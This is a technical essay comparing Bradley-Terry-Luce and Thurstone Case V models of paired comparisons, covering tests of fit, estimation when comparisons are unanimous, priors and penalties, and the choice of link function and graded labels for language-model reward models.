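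Yellott uses the same idea against Dawkins's threshold model. In that model, the animal can choose the worst of three objects only when its excitation passes all three thresholds, and it then takes each object with probability one third, instead of one half as with a pair. The probability of choosing the worst of three is therefore exactly two thirds of the probability of choosing it when the best is the only alternative, however attractive the middle object is. For the drinks, that gives 0.133. Yellott considers this prediction much too strong to be true in general, since making the middle object more attractive should make the worst one less likely to be chosen.

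But a test with three options depends on more than the link function. Luce's prediction for cocoa requires the choice axiom for larger sets as well as the logistic rule for pairs. The Case V prediction requires that every option have independent normal noise and that people pick the highest of three momentary values just as they pick the higher of two. If a judge chose cocoa 9% of the time, that would be evidence against Luce's axiom, but BTL could still be correct for her pair comparisons.

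The same limitation applies to Yellott's example of duplicated cups of coffee, tea and milk, which is also a practical experiment. Suppose the choice is only between coffee and tea, and a judge chooses coffee with probability 0.60. If the judge is instead offered ten identical cups of each, Luce's axiom still predicts 0.60 for coffee, whereas Case V with independent noise for each cup predicts 0.67. About 370 choices would distinguish the two models. The corresponding test with pairs, in which A is chosen over B and B over C with probability 0.60 each and the models predict the choice between A and C, needs 735,000.

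The figure of 0.67 depends on the doubtful assumption that identical cups have independent noise. An experimenter can check this first by duplicating only one of the drinks. With two cups of coffee and one of tea, Luce's axiom gives coffee a probability of 0.75, and Case V with independent noise gives 0.76. If the judge's impressions of the two coffees always rise and fall together, the probability stays at 0.60. Fewer than 80 choices are enough to tell 0.60 from 0.75. A probability of 0.60 would violate Luce's axiom for larger sets. It would also mean that offering ten cups of each drink can't distinguish normal from double exponential noise, because both would predict 0.60 in that test too.

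### Tests of overall fit

Most researchers who compared the models fitted them to a whole set of pairs and asked whether the fit was acceptable. Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons*, supplied the usual test for Case V,

χ² = n Σ(θ″ − θ′)² / 821,

where n is the number of observations per pair. The angles θ″ and θ′ are the inverse sines, in degrees, of the square roots of the fitted and observed proportions. This transformation gives every observed proportion about the same variance, 1/(4n) in squared radians. Converted to degrees, that is 821/n, so each term of the sum is a squared error divided by its variance. The test has (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 degrees of freedom for k objects, which is the number of pairs minus the k − 1 scale values that the experimenter fits.

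We can check the earlier calculation with Mosteller's formula. With adjacent preferences of 0.9, the BTL and Case V predictions for the outer pair are 2.21 degrees apart, so each trial adds about 0.006 to the expected chi-square. Reaching 80% power takes about 1,300 trials, which is between the 1,110 and 1,550 found above.

The formula also shows why a good fit is usually weak evidence about which model is right. Winsteps' *Baseball.txt*, a worked example in a statistics program's documentation, fits BTL to a baseball league of eight teams. Boston beat Cleveland in 11 of 23 games, and Washington beat Chicago in 12 of 21. Suppose that the best of three teams had a 0.6 probability of beating the second, the second had the same probability of beating the third, and each pair met 22 times. The difference between the models' predictions for the best and worst teams would add about 0.0002 to chi-square.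 Chance alone adds an average of one per degree of freedom, and eight teams give 21 degrees of freedom, so either model could easily pass this test if the other were true.

Hal Stern studied this problem with a family of models that contains both. In Stern (1990), *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models*, two objects compete like players who score points at random, each at its own rate, and the first to reach r points wins. With r = 1, the model is BTL, because the winner is whichever of two random alarms rings first. As r grows, the waiting times become sums of many independent intervals, and the model approaches Thurstone's. For adjacent preferences of 0.9, the upset rates for the outer pair are:

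| Points needed to win | Upsets per thousand |
|---|---|
| 1 (BTL) | 12.2 |
| 2 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 6.8 |
| no limit (Case V) | 5.2 |

Telling r = 1 from r = 2 would take about 8,800 trials even if the adjacent preferences were known exactly. Rejecting BTL because an experiment finds fewer upsets than BTL predicts is therefore evidence for lighter tails, but it doesn't show that the noise is normal.

In *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992), Stern fitted this family to several sets of sports results. The fits were adequate and almost identical for all values of r. He noted that earlier authors had found the same, including Jackson and Fleckenstein, who compared methods on colour preferences in 1957. These results justify using whichever model is convenient for data of that kind, but they don't establish that the models are equivalent.

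### Tests of the third probability

Bower collects four experiments in which two preferences are used to predict a third. Two tested rats in a T-shaped maze, and two tested students who chose between colour schemes for cars. He compares the results only with the BTL prediction. The table shows that prediction, recalculated from his rounded figures, and adds the prediction of Thurstone's Case V.

| Experiment | Given preferences | Predicted preference, BTL | Predicted preference, Case V | Observed |
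|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats, foods (Young) | sugar over wheat 0.55, wheat over casein 0.70 | sugar over casein 0.740 | 0.742 | 0.738 |
| Rats, food pellets (Bower) | six over two 0.992, four over two 0.960 | six over four 0.838 | 0.745 | 0.833 |
| Students, car colours (Estes) | red over blue 0.71, blue over yellow 0.73 | red over yellow 0.869 | 0.878 | 0.89 |
| Students, car colours (Bower) | 0.65 and 0.55 | 0.694 | 0.695 | 0.71 |

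Bower concludes that the product rule may count as a low-level law for such choices, but three of the four experiments support Case V just as well. Only the pellet experiment favors BTL. There the models' predictions differ by nine percentage points, and the observed value is almost exactly what BTL predicts. The gap is large because the unknown comparison is one step within a near-certain one. BTL divides odds of 124 by odds of 24, which gives a probability of about 0.84, while Case V subtracts a z-score of 1.75 from one of 2.41, which gives about 0.75.

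This is the most striking result in favour of BTL among these experiments, but it depends on an upset rate of 8 per thousand when rats chose between six pellets and two. Bower doesn't give the number of choices. Even with a thousand per pair, sampling error would leave the Case V prediction anywhere between about 0.64 and 0.83. If the upset rate had been 3 per thousand, Case V would have predicted the observed value and BTL would have been too high. Each preference also came from a separate group of rats, so differences between the groups could have produced the gap. The experiment would be worth repeating with several thousand choices per pair, since this would need no new theory and little new apparatus.

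Bower also tested Luce's axiom on larger sets. He asked 170 people for their first choice from every pair, every triple and the full set of four colour schemes. The ratio between the shares of two schemes, which should stay constant under the axiom, averaged 2.15 for pairs, 2.21 for triples and 2.19 for the set of four. Under Case V with independent noise, a ratio of 2.15 in pairs would rise to about 2.4 in triples and 2.5 in the set of four, if the added options lie near the middle. The averages are closer to Luce's prediction, but a single ratio from 170 people has a standard error of around a fifth of its value, and Bower says that no definite statistical statement is possible.

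Because numerical tests were so demanding, Bower looked for other evidence, including the effect of varying motivation. If hunger multiplies the strengths of all responses by the same factor, as the psychologist Clark Hull had supposed, a rule based on differences predicts that hungry animals will choose more decisively, while a rule based on ratios predicts no change. The test works only if Hull was right, because if hunger instead added the same amount to every strength, only the ratio rule would predict a change.

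He also proposed watching the animals decide. A rat at the fork of a maze often looks back and forth before entering an arm. Suppose it looks at each arm with probability one half, then enters that arm with probability P₁ if it is the first or P₂ if it is the second, and otherwise starts again. On each look, the rat enters the first arm with probability P₁/2 and the second with probability P₂/2, so it eventually enters the first with probability P₁/(P₁ + P₂), which is the BTL formula. With probabilities estimated from the data, the model accurately predicted how often two groups of 15 rats switched from looking at one arm to looking at the other. This supports the account of looking, but deriving the BTL formula also requires that the rats look at either arm first equally often and that each look be independent of the last.

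### Loudness judgments

Kornbrot (1978), in *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model*, obtained a much clearer rejection, though in a different task. Two students heard one tone at a time and assigned it to one of eight loudness categories. The tones were half a decibel apart, from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels. With neutral payoffs, students earned ten points for a correct answer and lost two for any error. With biased payoffs, they lost nine points for an overestimate and one for an underestimate. Kornbrot kept only sessions in which performance had levelled off, which left about 2,000 trials per student with neutral payoffs and 2,400 and 3,200 with biased ones.

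She compared three models. In Luce's choice model for this task, the probability of a response depends on its similarity to the tone and on a bias towards that response. In the two Thurstone models, the listener compares a fluctuating impression of the tone with fluctuating boundaries between categories, and the difference between impression and boundary follows either the logistic or the normal distribution. The chi-square values, where lower means a better fit, were:

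| Student and payoffs | Degrees of freedom | Choice model | Logistic Thurstone | Normal Thurstone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D.P., neutral | 30 | 56.9 | 36.7 | 40.4 |
| D.J., neutral | 21 | 52.6 | 29.1 | 31.6 |
| D.P., biased | 23 | 289.0 | 21.9 | 32.1 |
| D.J., biased | 20 | 245.5 | 19.6 | 15.5 |

The choice model fails badly, especially with biased payoffs. This doesn't defeat BTL, because the models are equivalent only when there are two tones and two responses. With three or more, the Thurstone models use cumulative probabilities across ordered categories and the choice model doesn't. The choice model also fits the same data far better if similarity declines with distance along a Gaussian curve instead of an exponential one.

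Comparing the last two columns tests the link function. Kornbrot finds little reason to prefer either form, and cites Burke and Zinnes's view that experiments effectively cannot distinguish the logistic from the normal. The totals are 107.3 for the logistic and 119.6 for the normal on 94 degrees of freedom. A difference of twelve would be respectable evidence for the logistic if it appeared consistently, but one of the four data sets accounts for ten points of it and another favours the normal. Kornbrot also estimated the parameters only from cells with more than five answers, which excluded the rare responses that are most informative about the tails. When she applied the same parameters to the rarer cells as well, both Thurstone models still fitted acceptably.

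Two features of her design would carry over to pair comparisons. First, she used biased payoffs, which greatly increased the difference between the models she was testing. This suggests calculating where the models' predictions differ most before collecting data. Second, she tested individual equations that each model implies, much as a triples function tests one prediction at a time. These tests were less powerful than the overall chi-square, which rejected the choice model even with neutral payoffs, but they showed that the choice model failed more because of its account of response bias than because of its account of similarity.

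## Estimating scale values when some comparisons are unanimous

The standard way to fit either model is maximum likelihood, which means finding the scale values that make the recorded answers most probable. Let w(a,b) be the number of times people chose a over b. If the answers are independent, the logarithm of their probability is, apart from a constant,

ln L = Σ [ w(a,b) ln F(s(a) − s(b)) + w(b,a) ln F(s(b) − s(a)) ],

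where the sum runs over all pairs, and F is the logistic function for BTL and N for Case V.

At the maximum of the likelihood, BTL predicts exactly as many choices of each object as people made, a property Butler and Whelan (2000) use repeatedly in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. Case V also makes the differences between actual and predicted choices sum to zero for each object, but first multiplies each pair's difference by φ(x)/[N(x)(1 − N(x))], where x is the difference between the two scale values. This weight is 1.60 when two objects are equal and 3.29 when they are three units apart, so an upset in a lopsided pair moves the Case V estimates more.

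Zermelo's method for finding the BTL maximum starts from arbitrary strengths and repeatedly replaces each one with

v(a) = W(a) / Σ [ n(a,b) / (v(a) + v(b)) ],

where W(a) is the total number of choices of a, n(a,b) is the number of comparisons between a and b, and the sum runs over a's rivals. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, shows that no round ever lowers the likelihood. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) gives an equally simple formula that reaches the same answer, in some cases over a hundred times faster. Most users need neither, because both models are forms of regression that standard software can fit, as Critchlow and Fligner (1991) pointed out in *Paired Comparison, Triple Comparison, and Ranking Experiments as Generalized Linear Models*. Each comparison becomes a row with +1 for one object, −1 for the other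 and zeros elsewhere. Logistic regression then fits BTL, and probit regression fits Case V.

### Ten answers out of ten

Suppose the only data are ten comparisons of coffee with cocoa, and the judge chose coffee every time. If p is the probability of choosing coffee, the likelihood is p¹⁰, which keeps rising until p = 1. It is 0.35 at p = 0.9, 0.90 at p = 0.99, and 0.99 at p = 0.999. In both models, a larger difference between the two scale values therefore always fits better, so the estimated difference is infinite. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, works through the same problem with five wins out of five. He regards the infinite estimate as a faithful summary of the likelihood but seldom a satisfactory prediction.

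The answers are compatible with a much weaker preference. If p were 0.74, all ten answers would still be coffee about 5% of the time, so the one-sided 95% lower bound on p is about 0.74. This corresponds to a difference in scale value of 1.05 in BTL or 0.65 in Case V. A unanimous comparison therefore sets a minimum for the difference but no maximum. Even a hundred unanimous answers would raise the lower bound on p only to 0.97.

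### Ford's condition

With more than two objects, the estimates may still be finite when one pair is unanimous. In 1957 Ford proved that BTL has finite and unique estimates if and only if, however we split the objects into two groups, some object in each group was chosen at least once over an object in the other.

Hunter explains why the condition is necessary. If group A won every comparison with group B, each doubling of the strengths in A would raise the likelihood, so the likelihood would have no maximum. If nobody compared the two groups, the data would provide no basis for placing one relative to the other.

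Ford's condition is sufficient because it rules out infinite differences between scale values. Suppose the condition holds, but a's scale value rises without limit above b's. The condition guarantees a chain of wins from b to a: b beat some object, which beat another, and so on until one of them beat a. As the distance between a and b grows, at least one of these wins becomes an increasingly extreme upset, so its probability goes to zero and the likelihood does too. This argument doesn't depend on the logistic function, so it also applies to Case V. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes similar results for general models of pairwise comparison.

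Suppose a judge makes ten comparisons for each of four pairs of drinks, with these results:

| Pair | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee–tea | 7–3 | 7–3 |
| Tea–cocoa | 7–3 | 10–0 |
| Cocoa–milk | 7–3 | 7–3 |
| Coffee–milk | 10–0 | 10–0 |

The first judge never chose milk over coffee, but she sometimes chose milk over cocoa, cocoa over tea and tea over coffee. This chain keeps the estimates finite. BTL gives a preference probability of 0.741 for each neighbouring pair and 0.959 for coffee over milk. Case V gives 0.739 and 0.972.

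The second judge's answers differ in only three comparisons, but she never chose cocoa or milk over coffee or tea, so the gap between the two groups' estimates grows without limit. Within each group, the ratio of strengths is still finite, at 7 to 3. The fitted probability of choosing either coffee or tea over either cocoa or milk is one, even for coffee over cocoa and tea over milk, which she never compared. If she had chosen cocoa over tea once in the ten trials, the estimates would be finite, and BTL would give a probability of 0.985 for coffee over milk.

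Finite estimates can still predict choices poorly. If a judge always chose coffee over tea, tea over cocoa and cocoa over coffee, every comparison would be unanimous and Ford's condition would hold. Both models would then give all three drinks the same scale value and predict that she chooses at random within each pair.

### Detecting divergence

Software often gives no clear warning that an estimate is infinite. It may stop at some large difference that depends on its settings and report it. If a BTL fit to the ten-out-of-ten data stopped at a difference of 20, the usual formula would give a standard error of about 7,000. A user who divided the difference by its standard error would conclude that there was no evidence of any preference, although an indifferent judge would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing coffee all ten times. Butler and Whelan report that when a fitting procedure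 reaches its iteration limit, the usual reason is that some estimates don't exist.

It is safer to check before fitting. Draw an arrow from a to b whenever a beat b at least once, then look for paths along the arrows. Butler and Whelan prove that the paths between two objects determine what maximum likelihood gives for that pair in BTL:

| Paths between a and b | Fitted preference probability |
|---|---|
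| In both directions | strictly between zero and one |
| Only from a to b | one |
| Only from b to a | zero |
| In neither direction | undetermined |

A standard algorithm finds all the paths in time proportional to the cube of the number of objects. Glickman also recommends looking for groups that are nearly separated. If a single upset connects two groups, the estimated distance between them depends on that one answer, which may have been entered by mistake.

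*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that Ford's condition can't be checked until the data have been collected, but an experimenter can estimate in advance how likely it is to fail. Suppose ten objects stand in a row and a judge compares only neighbours, ten times each. Any unanimous pair then breaks the condition. If the judge prefers one object in each pair with probability 0.75, the chance that the estimates will be finite is 59%, and it falls to 2% if that probability is 0.9.

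### Dropping or adding answers

Early users of Thurstone's method converted each observed frequency into a difference with N⁻¹ and averaged the differences. Because N⁻¹(1) is infinite, they dropped the extreme frequencies. This discards information, since a unanimous pair is evidence of a large difference. For the first judge above, dropping the coffee–milk answers lowers the BTL estimate for that pair from 0.959 to 0.927. For the second judge, dropping the unanimous answers leaves two groups with no comparisons between them, and for the ten-out-of-ten example it leaves no data.

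Dropping unanimous pairs also introduces a bias, because whether a pair is kept depends on its result. If the preference probability is 0.9 and each pair receives ten answers, the pairs that are not unanimous have an average observed frequency of only 0.85. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, simulated a thousand experiments in Case V with known scale values. Dropping unanimous pairs made the estimated distances too short on average, and plain maximum likelihood made them too long.

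Another remedy is to add a small number of imaginary answers, δ, to each side of a pair. After n unanimous answers, the fitted upset rate is

δ / (n + 2δ).

Adding half an answer to each side changes ten out of ten to 10.5 out of 11, or 0.955. This corresponds to a difference in scale values of 3.04 in BTL and 1.69 in Case V. Adding one answer to each side instead gives a fitted probability of 0.917.

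Glickman suggests choosing δ by asking how likely a second win should be after a single win and no other information. A probability of 0.75 corresponds to δ = 1/2, two thirds to δ = 1, and 0.99 to δ = 1/98. For a pair with ten wins out of ten, these choices give estimated upset rates of 1 in 22, 1 in 12 and 1 in 982. The data are the same in each case, so the estimated upset rate for a unanimous pair depends almost entirely on the analyst's choice of δ.

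The estimates also depend on which pairs receive the imaginary answers. Adding some to every pair always restores Ford's condition, and *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) adds a small amount to the win counts for this purpose. But an imaginary tie between two objects that nobody compared still counts as evidence that they are similar. For the second judge, adding half an answer to each side of the four pairs she compared gives a BTL probability of 0.929 for tea over cocoa. Doing the same for the other two pairs as well lowers that probability to 0.875.

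### Priors and penalties

A prior distribution describes which scale values are plausible before anyone has answered. Maximising the likelihood multiplied by the prior gives finite estimates if the prior falls off fast enough at large differences. Non-Bayesian analysts do the equivalent by subtracting a penalty for large scale values from the log-likelihood. For example, the ridge penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared scale values and corresponds to independent normal priors.

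Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, proposes requirements for a fair prior when the objects are sports teams. One is that adding a team that has played no games should not change the predictions for the others. Adding imaginary games between every pair of teams violates this requirement, because the new team would tie with all the others and pull their scale values closer together. Independent normal priors satisfy it, and so does what Glickman calls a phantom player, an imaginary object with a scale value fixed at zero, against which every real object is given the same small number of wins and losses.

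Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, study a penalty derived from the model, which is larger where the answers would carry little information about the scale values. They prove that this penalty gives finite estimates for the logistic and normal links. For a single pair in BTL, applying it is the same as adding half an answer in favor of each item.

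The results for ten answers out of ten are:

| Remedy | Preference probability, BTL | Preference probability, Case V |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Half an answer added to each side | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| One answer added to each side | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| Jeffreys-prior penalty | 0.955 | 0.967 |
| Normal prior with standard deviation 1 | 0.894 | 0.961 |

The two models differ most in the last row, mainly because a Case V unit is much larger than a BTL unit. A prior with the same numerical standard deviation is therefore a stronger assumption in BTL. If the BTL prior has a standard deviation of 1.702 instead, BTL gives 0.949. Anyone who switches link functions also has to convert the prior.

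Cross-validation can help set the strength of a penalty. The analyst leaves out part of the data, fits the rest with several penalties and keeps the one that best predicts the omitted part. Glickman applied this to the 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball season. The best penalty added 40 wins and 40 losses against a phantom player to every team's record, and reduced Milwaukee's estimated probability of beating Colorado from 0.797 to 0.708. The ordinary estimates were already finite, so the penalty was needed only to improve predictions. Glickman warns that small or highly separated data sets, which most need a penalty, may contain too little information for cross-validation.

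*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) takes a fully Bayesian approach to comparisons of students' work. It gives the scale values a normal prior, estimates the prior's spread together with the scale values, and draws thousands of plausible sets of scale values instead of one best set. The draws show how uncertain a large difference is, which a single estimate such as 0.955 does not show. For instance, with a uniform prior on p, ten answers out of ten leave a 5% probability that p is below 0.76.

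All these priors assume that the objects are broadly similar, which is reasonable for essays by one class of students but not if the experimenter has included a blank page to check that the judges are paying attention. In simulations by Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, one earlier normal prior greatly narrowed the confidence intervals while making the estimates much less accurate. Their own prior, built from the distances suggested by all the compared pairs, reduced the error, especially in small samples.

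### Why a lapse rate is not enough

With a lapse rate λ, the estimate is still infinite when all ten answers out of ten agree, because the recorded probability (1 − λ)p + λ/2 still increases with p. A fixed lapse rate can even make a finite estimate infinite. If λ is 2% and the judge chose coffee 99 times out of 100, plain BTL gives a difference of 4.6, but the model with lapses fits p = 1, with the one other choice explained as a lapse. Ford's condition then no longer guarantees finite estimates, and the analyst needs a prior as well.

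Lapse rates address a different problem: a few careless answers can make a large difference look small. But a single pair can't determine both the lapse rate λ and the preference probability p. Nine choices out of ten fit a preference probability of 0.9 with no lapses exactly as well as a preference probability of 1 with a lapse rate of 20%. The lapse rate therefore has to be estimated from other pairs.

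Lapses matter less to someone who needs only a ranking. In simulations with moderate noise, Jayasinghe and colleagues replaced 30% of the answers with random ones and found little effect on the ranking. Random answers would distort the distances much more. If 30% of answers are random, a preference of 0.9 is recorded as 0.78, which shrinks the log-odds from 2.20 to 1.27. For a preference of 0.99, the log-odds shrink from 4.60 to 1.68.

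### Choosing further comparisons

Every remedy so far replaces missing information with an assumption. An experimenter who can collect more answers can get the information instead, but repeating the unanimous comparison is usually slow. If coffee is preferred to cocoa with probability 0.99, it takes a hundred answers on average before someone chooses cocoa. If both are instead compared with a third drink halfway between them on the scale, the preference probability in each comparison is 0.909 under BTL, and the less preferred drink is first chosen after about eleven answers on average. However, the distance from coffee to cocoa then depends on the link function.

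Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk likewise recommend comparing neighbours. In their simulations with five objects, comparing only the four neighbouring pairs gave more stable results than spreading the same number of answers over all ten pairs, with similar accuracy. They consider scaling especially unreliable once the preference probability exceeds about 0.91. The most efficient step for a long chain is close to this, at 0.92, but that figure assumes many answers per step. With ten answers, a pair at 0.92 has a 43% chance of being unanimous, and about 56 answers are needed to bring that chance below 1%. Small experiments should therefore use neighbours that are closer together on the scale.

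Usually nobody knows in advance which objects are neighbours, so recent methods use earlier answers to choose each pair. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, simulated six procedures for judging 8, 16 or 32 sounds, with 10% to 40% of the judgments reversed at random. Their own procedure, which pairs sounds with similar current scores while keeping the design balanced, produced the best rankings. A Bayesian procedure that picks the most informative pairs generally gave the most robust scores, but simpler sorting methods sometimes did better when noise was high. Repeated knockout tournaments were no better than choosing pairs at random. Jayasinghe and colleagues also found that the best rule depends on the noise. Choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome worked best at low and moderate noise levels, but at the highest levels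 it was better to choose the pair expected to separate the objects most clearly overall.

The second judge should compare tea with cocoa again, since they are the closest drinks on either side of the gap. The experimenter should fix the number of questions in advance, because stopping at the first upset would inflate the observed upset rate for that pair to an average of about 16% if the true rate is 5%. If the new answers are also unanimous, they will still raise the lower bound on the preference probability, and the experimenter can report that bound alongside any estimate that depends on a prior.

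## Choosing a link function and labels for a reward model

Developers of reward models usually collect one answer per pair, so every comparison in their data is unanimous. If each response had its own free scale value, as the drinks did, all the estimated reward gaps would be infinite. They stay finite mainly because one network scores every response, so an answer about one pair also changes the scores of responses in similar pairs. Developers still have to choose a link function, which determines how strongly each answer changes the scores, and a type of label, which determines how much information each answer provides.

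### Two losses and their gradients

Let d be the reward gap, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. BTL gives the recorded choice a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so maximising the likelihood means minimising the sum, over all pairs, of

L(d) = −ln[1/(1 + e^(−d))] = ln(1 + e^(−d)).

This is the usual reward-model loss. Its Thurstone counterpart is

L(d) = −ln N(d).

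Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive these formulas from one set of assumptions about annotators. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the true value of each response and picks the response with the higher total. The same annotator would always give the same answer for a given pair, so the randomness comes from which annotator receives it. The distribution of these biases determines the link function.

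The derivatives of the two losses are

logistic: −1/(1 + e^d)  normal: −φ(d)/N(d).

The size of the derivative measures how strongly one answer pushes the reward gap. Under the logistic link, it equals the probability the model assigned to the other answer, so it can never exceed one. Under the normal link, it has no upper limit, because when d is far below zero, N(d) is close to φ(d)/|d|. The size of the derivative is then close to |d|, which grows with the model's error.

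The next table compares the two pulls, using the conversion rate of 1.596 that matches the slopes of the two curves at zero.

| Reward gap (chosen minus rejected) | Pull, logistic | Pull, normal |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.998 | 2.50 |
| −4 | 0.982 | 1.77 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 1.09 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0002 |

A developer who swaps the links without this conversion also changes the speed of training, since the unconverted normal pull at zero is 0.80 instead of 0.50. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, studies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper proves that a scale factor inside the loss also multiplies the gradient, whatever the link function. In its experiments, the first gradients stayed proportional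 to that factor to within about 2% over a twentyfold range. An apparent advantage of one link could therefore come from larger training steps.

### Mislabelled pairs

Suppose the network already scores a clearly better response four units above its rival, and an annotator clicks on the wrong one. The gap for that record is −4. Under the logistic link, its pull of 0.98 cancels the pulls of 55 correctly labelled pairs with a gap of 4. Under the normal link, the same record cancels 163. When the scores differ by six units, the numbers are about 400 and 11,800. Each number equals the odds the model gives to the better response, so a wrong label cancels more correct ones when the model gives mistakes a lower probability.

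Sun and colleagues treat error rates of 5% to 38% as realistic for human annotators. Most of these errors are presumably on close pairs, where the normal and logistic links hardly differ. But if even a small share were on obvious pairs, they would have a large effect on a reward model with a normal link.

Paul Christiano and colleagues met this problem in 2017, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an early work on learning rewards from people's comparisons of short video clips. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. With this lapse rate, the probability of a recorded choice is 0.9p + 0.05, which lies between 0.05 and 0.95 however large the reward gap is. The loss for a single pair becomes

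−ln[0.9F(d) + 0.05],

and it can never exceed −ln 0.05, or about 3. The pull on a badly misjudged pair now fades instead of levelling off or growing. At a gap of −4, it is 0.24 for the logistic link and 0.18 for the normal one. With a lapse rate in the loss, robustness to mislabelled pairs is therefore no longer a reason to prefer the logistic. The drawback is that the network also learns little from correct answers that it has badly misjudged, which may be a problem early in training.

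The standard loss that Lambert describes has no such term. Kruzhilov lists a different correction, known as cDPO, which assumes that a share ε of the labels point the wrong way:

−(1 − ε) ln F(d) − ε ln F(−d).

With a logistic link and ε = 0.05, this loss is smallest at a gap of 2.94, where the preference probability is 0.95, so one answer can no longer push the gap to infinity. However, the size of the gradient with respect to the gap still approaches 0.95 for a badly misjudged pair. Unlike a lapse rate, this version therefore doesn't stop mislabelled pairs from influencing the fit.

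### Reward gaps for slight and near-certain preferences

The two links also translate the same preference probability into different reward gaps. The table again gives them the same slope at zero.

| Preference probability | Reward gap, logistic | Reward gap, normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 2.05 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.71 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 4.93 |

Raising the preference probability from 0.99 to 0.999 widens the reward gap by 2.3 units under the logistic link but by only 1.2 under the normal link. The gap at 0.999 is 17 times the gap at 0.6 under the logistic link and 12 times under the normal link.

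### What a single answer leaves out

These gaps assume that the network knows the preference probability, but its training data contain only a choice for each pair. It can recover the probability if it recognises that many pairs are alike. Suppose annotators prefer a response with a working code example to one without in 99 of 100 pairs, and prefer a response with a friendly opening in 60 of 100. If the network gives the same gap d to all the pairs in one of these groups, and p is the share of pairs in which annotators chose the response with the feature, the average loss is

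−p ln F(d) − (1 − p) ln F(−d),

which is smallest when F(d) = p. With the logistic link, the network learns a gap of 4.6 for the code example and 0.41 for the friendly opening. It learns the difference entirely from the exceptions: one in the first group and forty in the second. If the network instead memorises individual pairs, it can explain every exception separately, and both gaps grow.

Sun and colleagues contrast reward-model data with public leaderboards that rank language models by people's votes. One leaderboard had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, averaging more than 26,000 per model, while a response in reward-model data usually appears in only one comparison. They prove that a network trained with the BTL loss can still recover the true rewards, up to an added constant, as the number of answers grows. The proof requires that the true reward vary smoothly with the network's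 numerical representation of a response, and that near-certain preferences be rare in the data. Their bound on the error in a reward gap has p(1 − p) in a denominator, where p is the preference probability, and this factor is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. They conclude that most comparisons should be between responses of similar quality.

Processing the same answers further can't fully replace the missing information. Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, point out that a choice between two responses provides too little information to train a model of continuous rewards. They use an existing reward model's scores as training targets, after removing the roughly 25% of pairs in which that model disagrees with the annotator. Their method improves accuracy on several benchmarks, but the sizes of the gaps between rewards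 still come from the old model and its link function. Some of the removed pairs are also the exceptions that distinguish a slight preference from a strong one.

### Graded answers

The most direct remedy is to ask how much better the chosen response is. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, analyses a study in which 30 secretaries compared five typewriter ribbons on a seven-point scale, from a strong preference for one ribbon to a strong preference for the other. When comparing ribbons 3 and 4, 12 secretaries strongly preferred ribbon 3, 13 moderately preferred it and one mildly preferred it. Three had no preference, and one moderately preferred ribbon 4. If the secretaries had only been asked which ribbon they preferred, the 26 who favoured ribbon 3 would all have given the same answer.

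One of Agresti's models adds noise to the difference between two scale values and divides the result into intervals, one for each grade. With logistic noise and the boundaries estimated for the ribbons, a noisy difference between −0.37 and 0.37 produces no preference, one from 0.37 to 0.83 a mild preference, one from 0.83 to 2.40 a moderate preference, and one above 2.40 a strong preference. With only two grades, the model reduces to BTL, or to Case V if the noise is normal.

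The same formula can serve as a reward-model loss. The probability of the answer "mildly better" is then

F(0.83 − d) − F(0.37 − d),

which is highest at d = 0.60, halfway between the boundaries. A moderate preference is most probable at a gap of 1.6. Under the ordinary loss, any answer in favour of a response pushes its gap upwards without end. With grades, only the strongest one does.

This assumes that all annotators mean the same thing by "mildly" and "moderately". Developers who code the grades as 1, 2 and 3 also assume that the steps between them are equal. Agresti estimated the three grades in a related model at 1.93, 2.32 and 3, which puts mild and moderate preferences much closer together than equal spacing does. However, equal steps fitted the ribbon data about as well, so 300 answers were too few to decide between the two spacings. Annotators can also give a number directly. *On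 Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) describes a family of models in which the answer is any value from −1 to 1, with BTL as the special case that allows only the two endpoints.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) puts the grades into the reward model's output instead. For each response, the network assigns a probability to every rating on a fixed scale. The preference probability is the chance that a rating drawn for one response exceeds a rating drawn for the other. The distribution over ratings resembles a discriminal process whose shape the network learns separately for each response. Because the ratings have limits, the preference probability can be exactly one, which happens when all the ratings with positive probability for one response lie above all those for the other. Developers can also label each response as good, normal or bad.

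The best of these models averaged 74.2 across four benchmarks, compared with 68.6 for a Bradley-Terry reward model of similar size. But the two started from different language models, and the Bradley-Terry model scored higher on two of the four benchmarks. The quality labels changed the averages by less than half a point at that size, so these results don't show how much grading itself helps.

### Ties and repeated judgments

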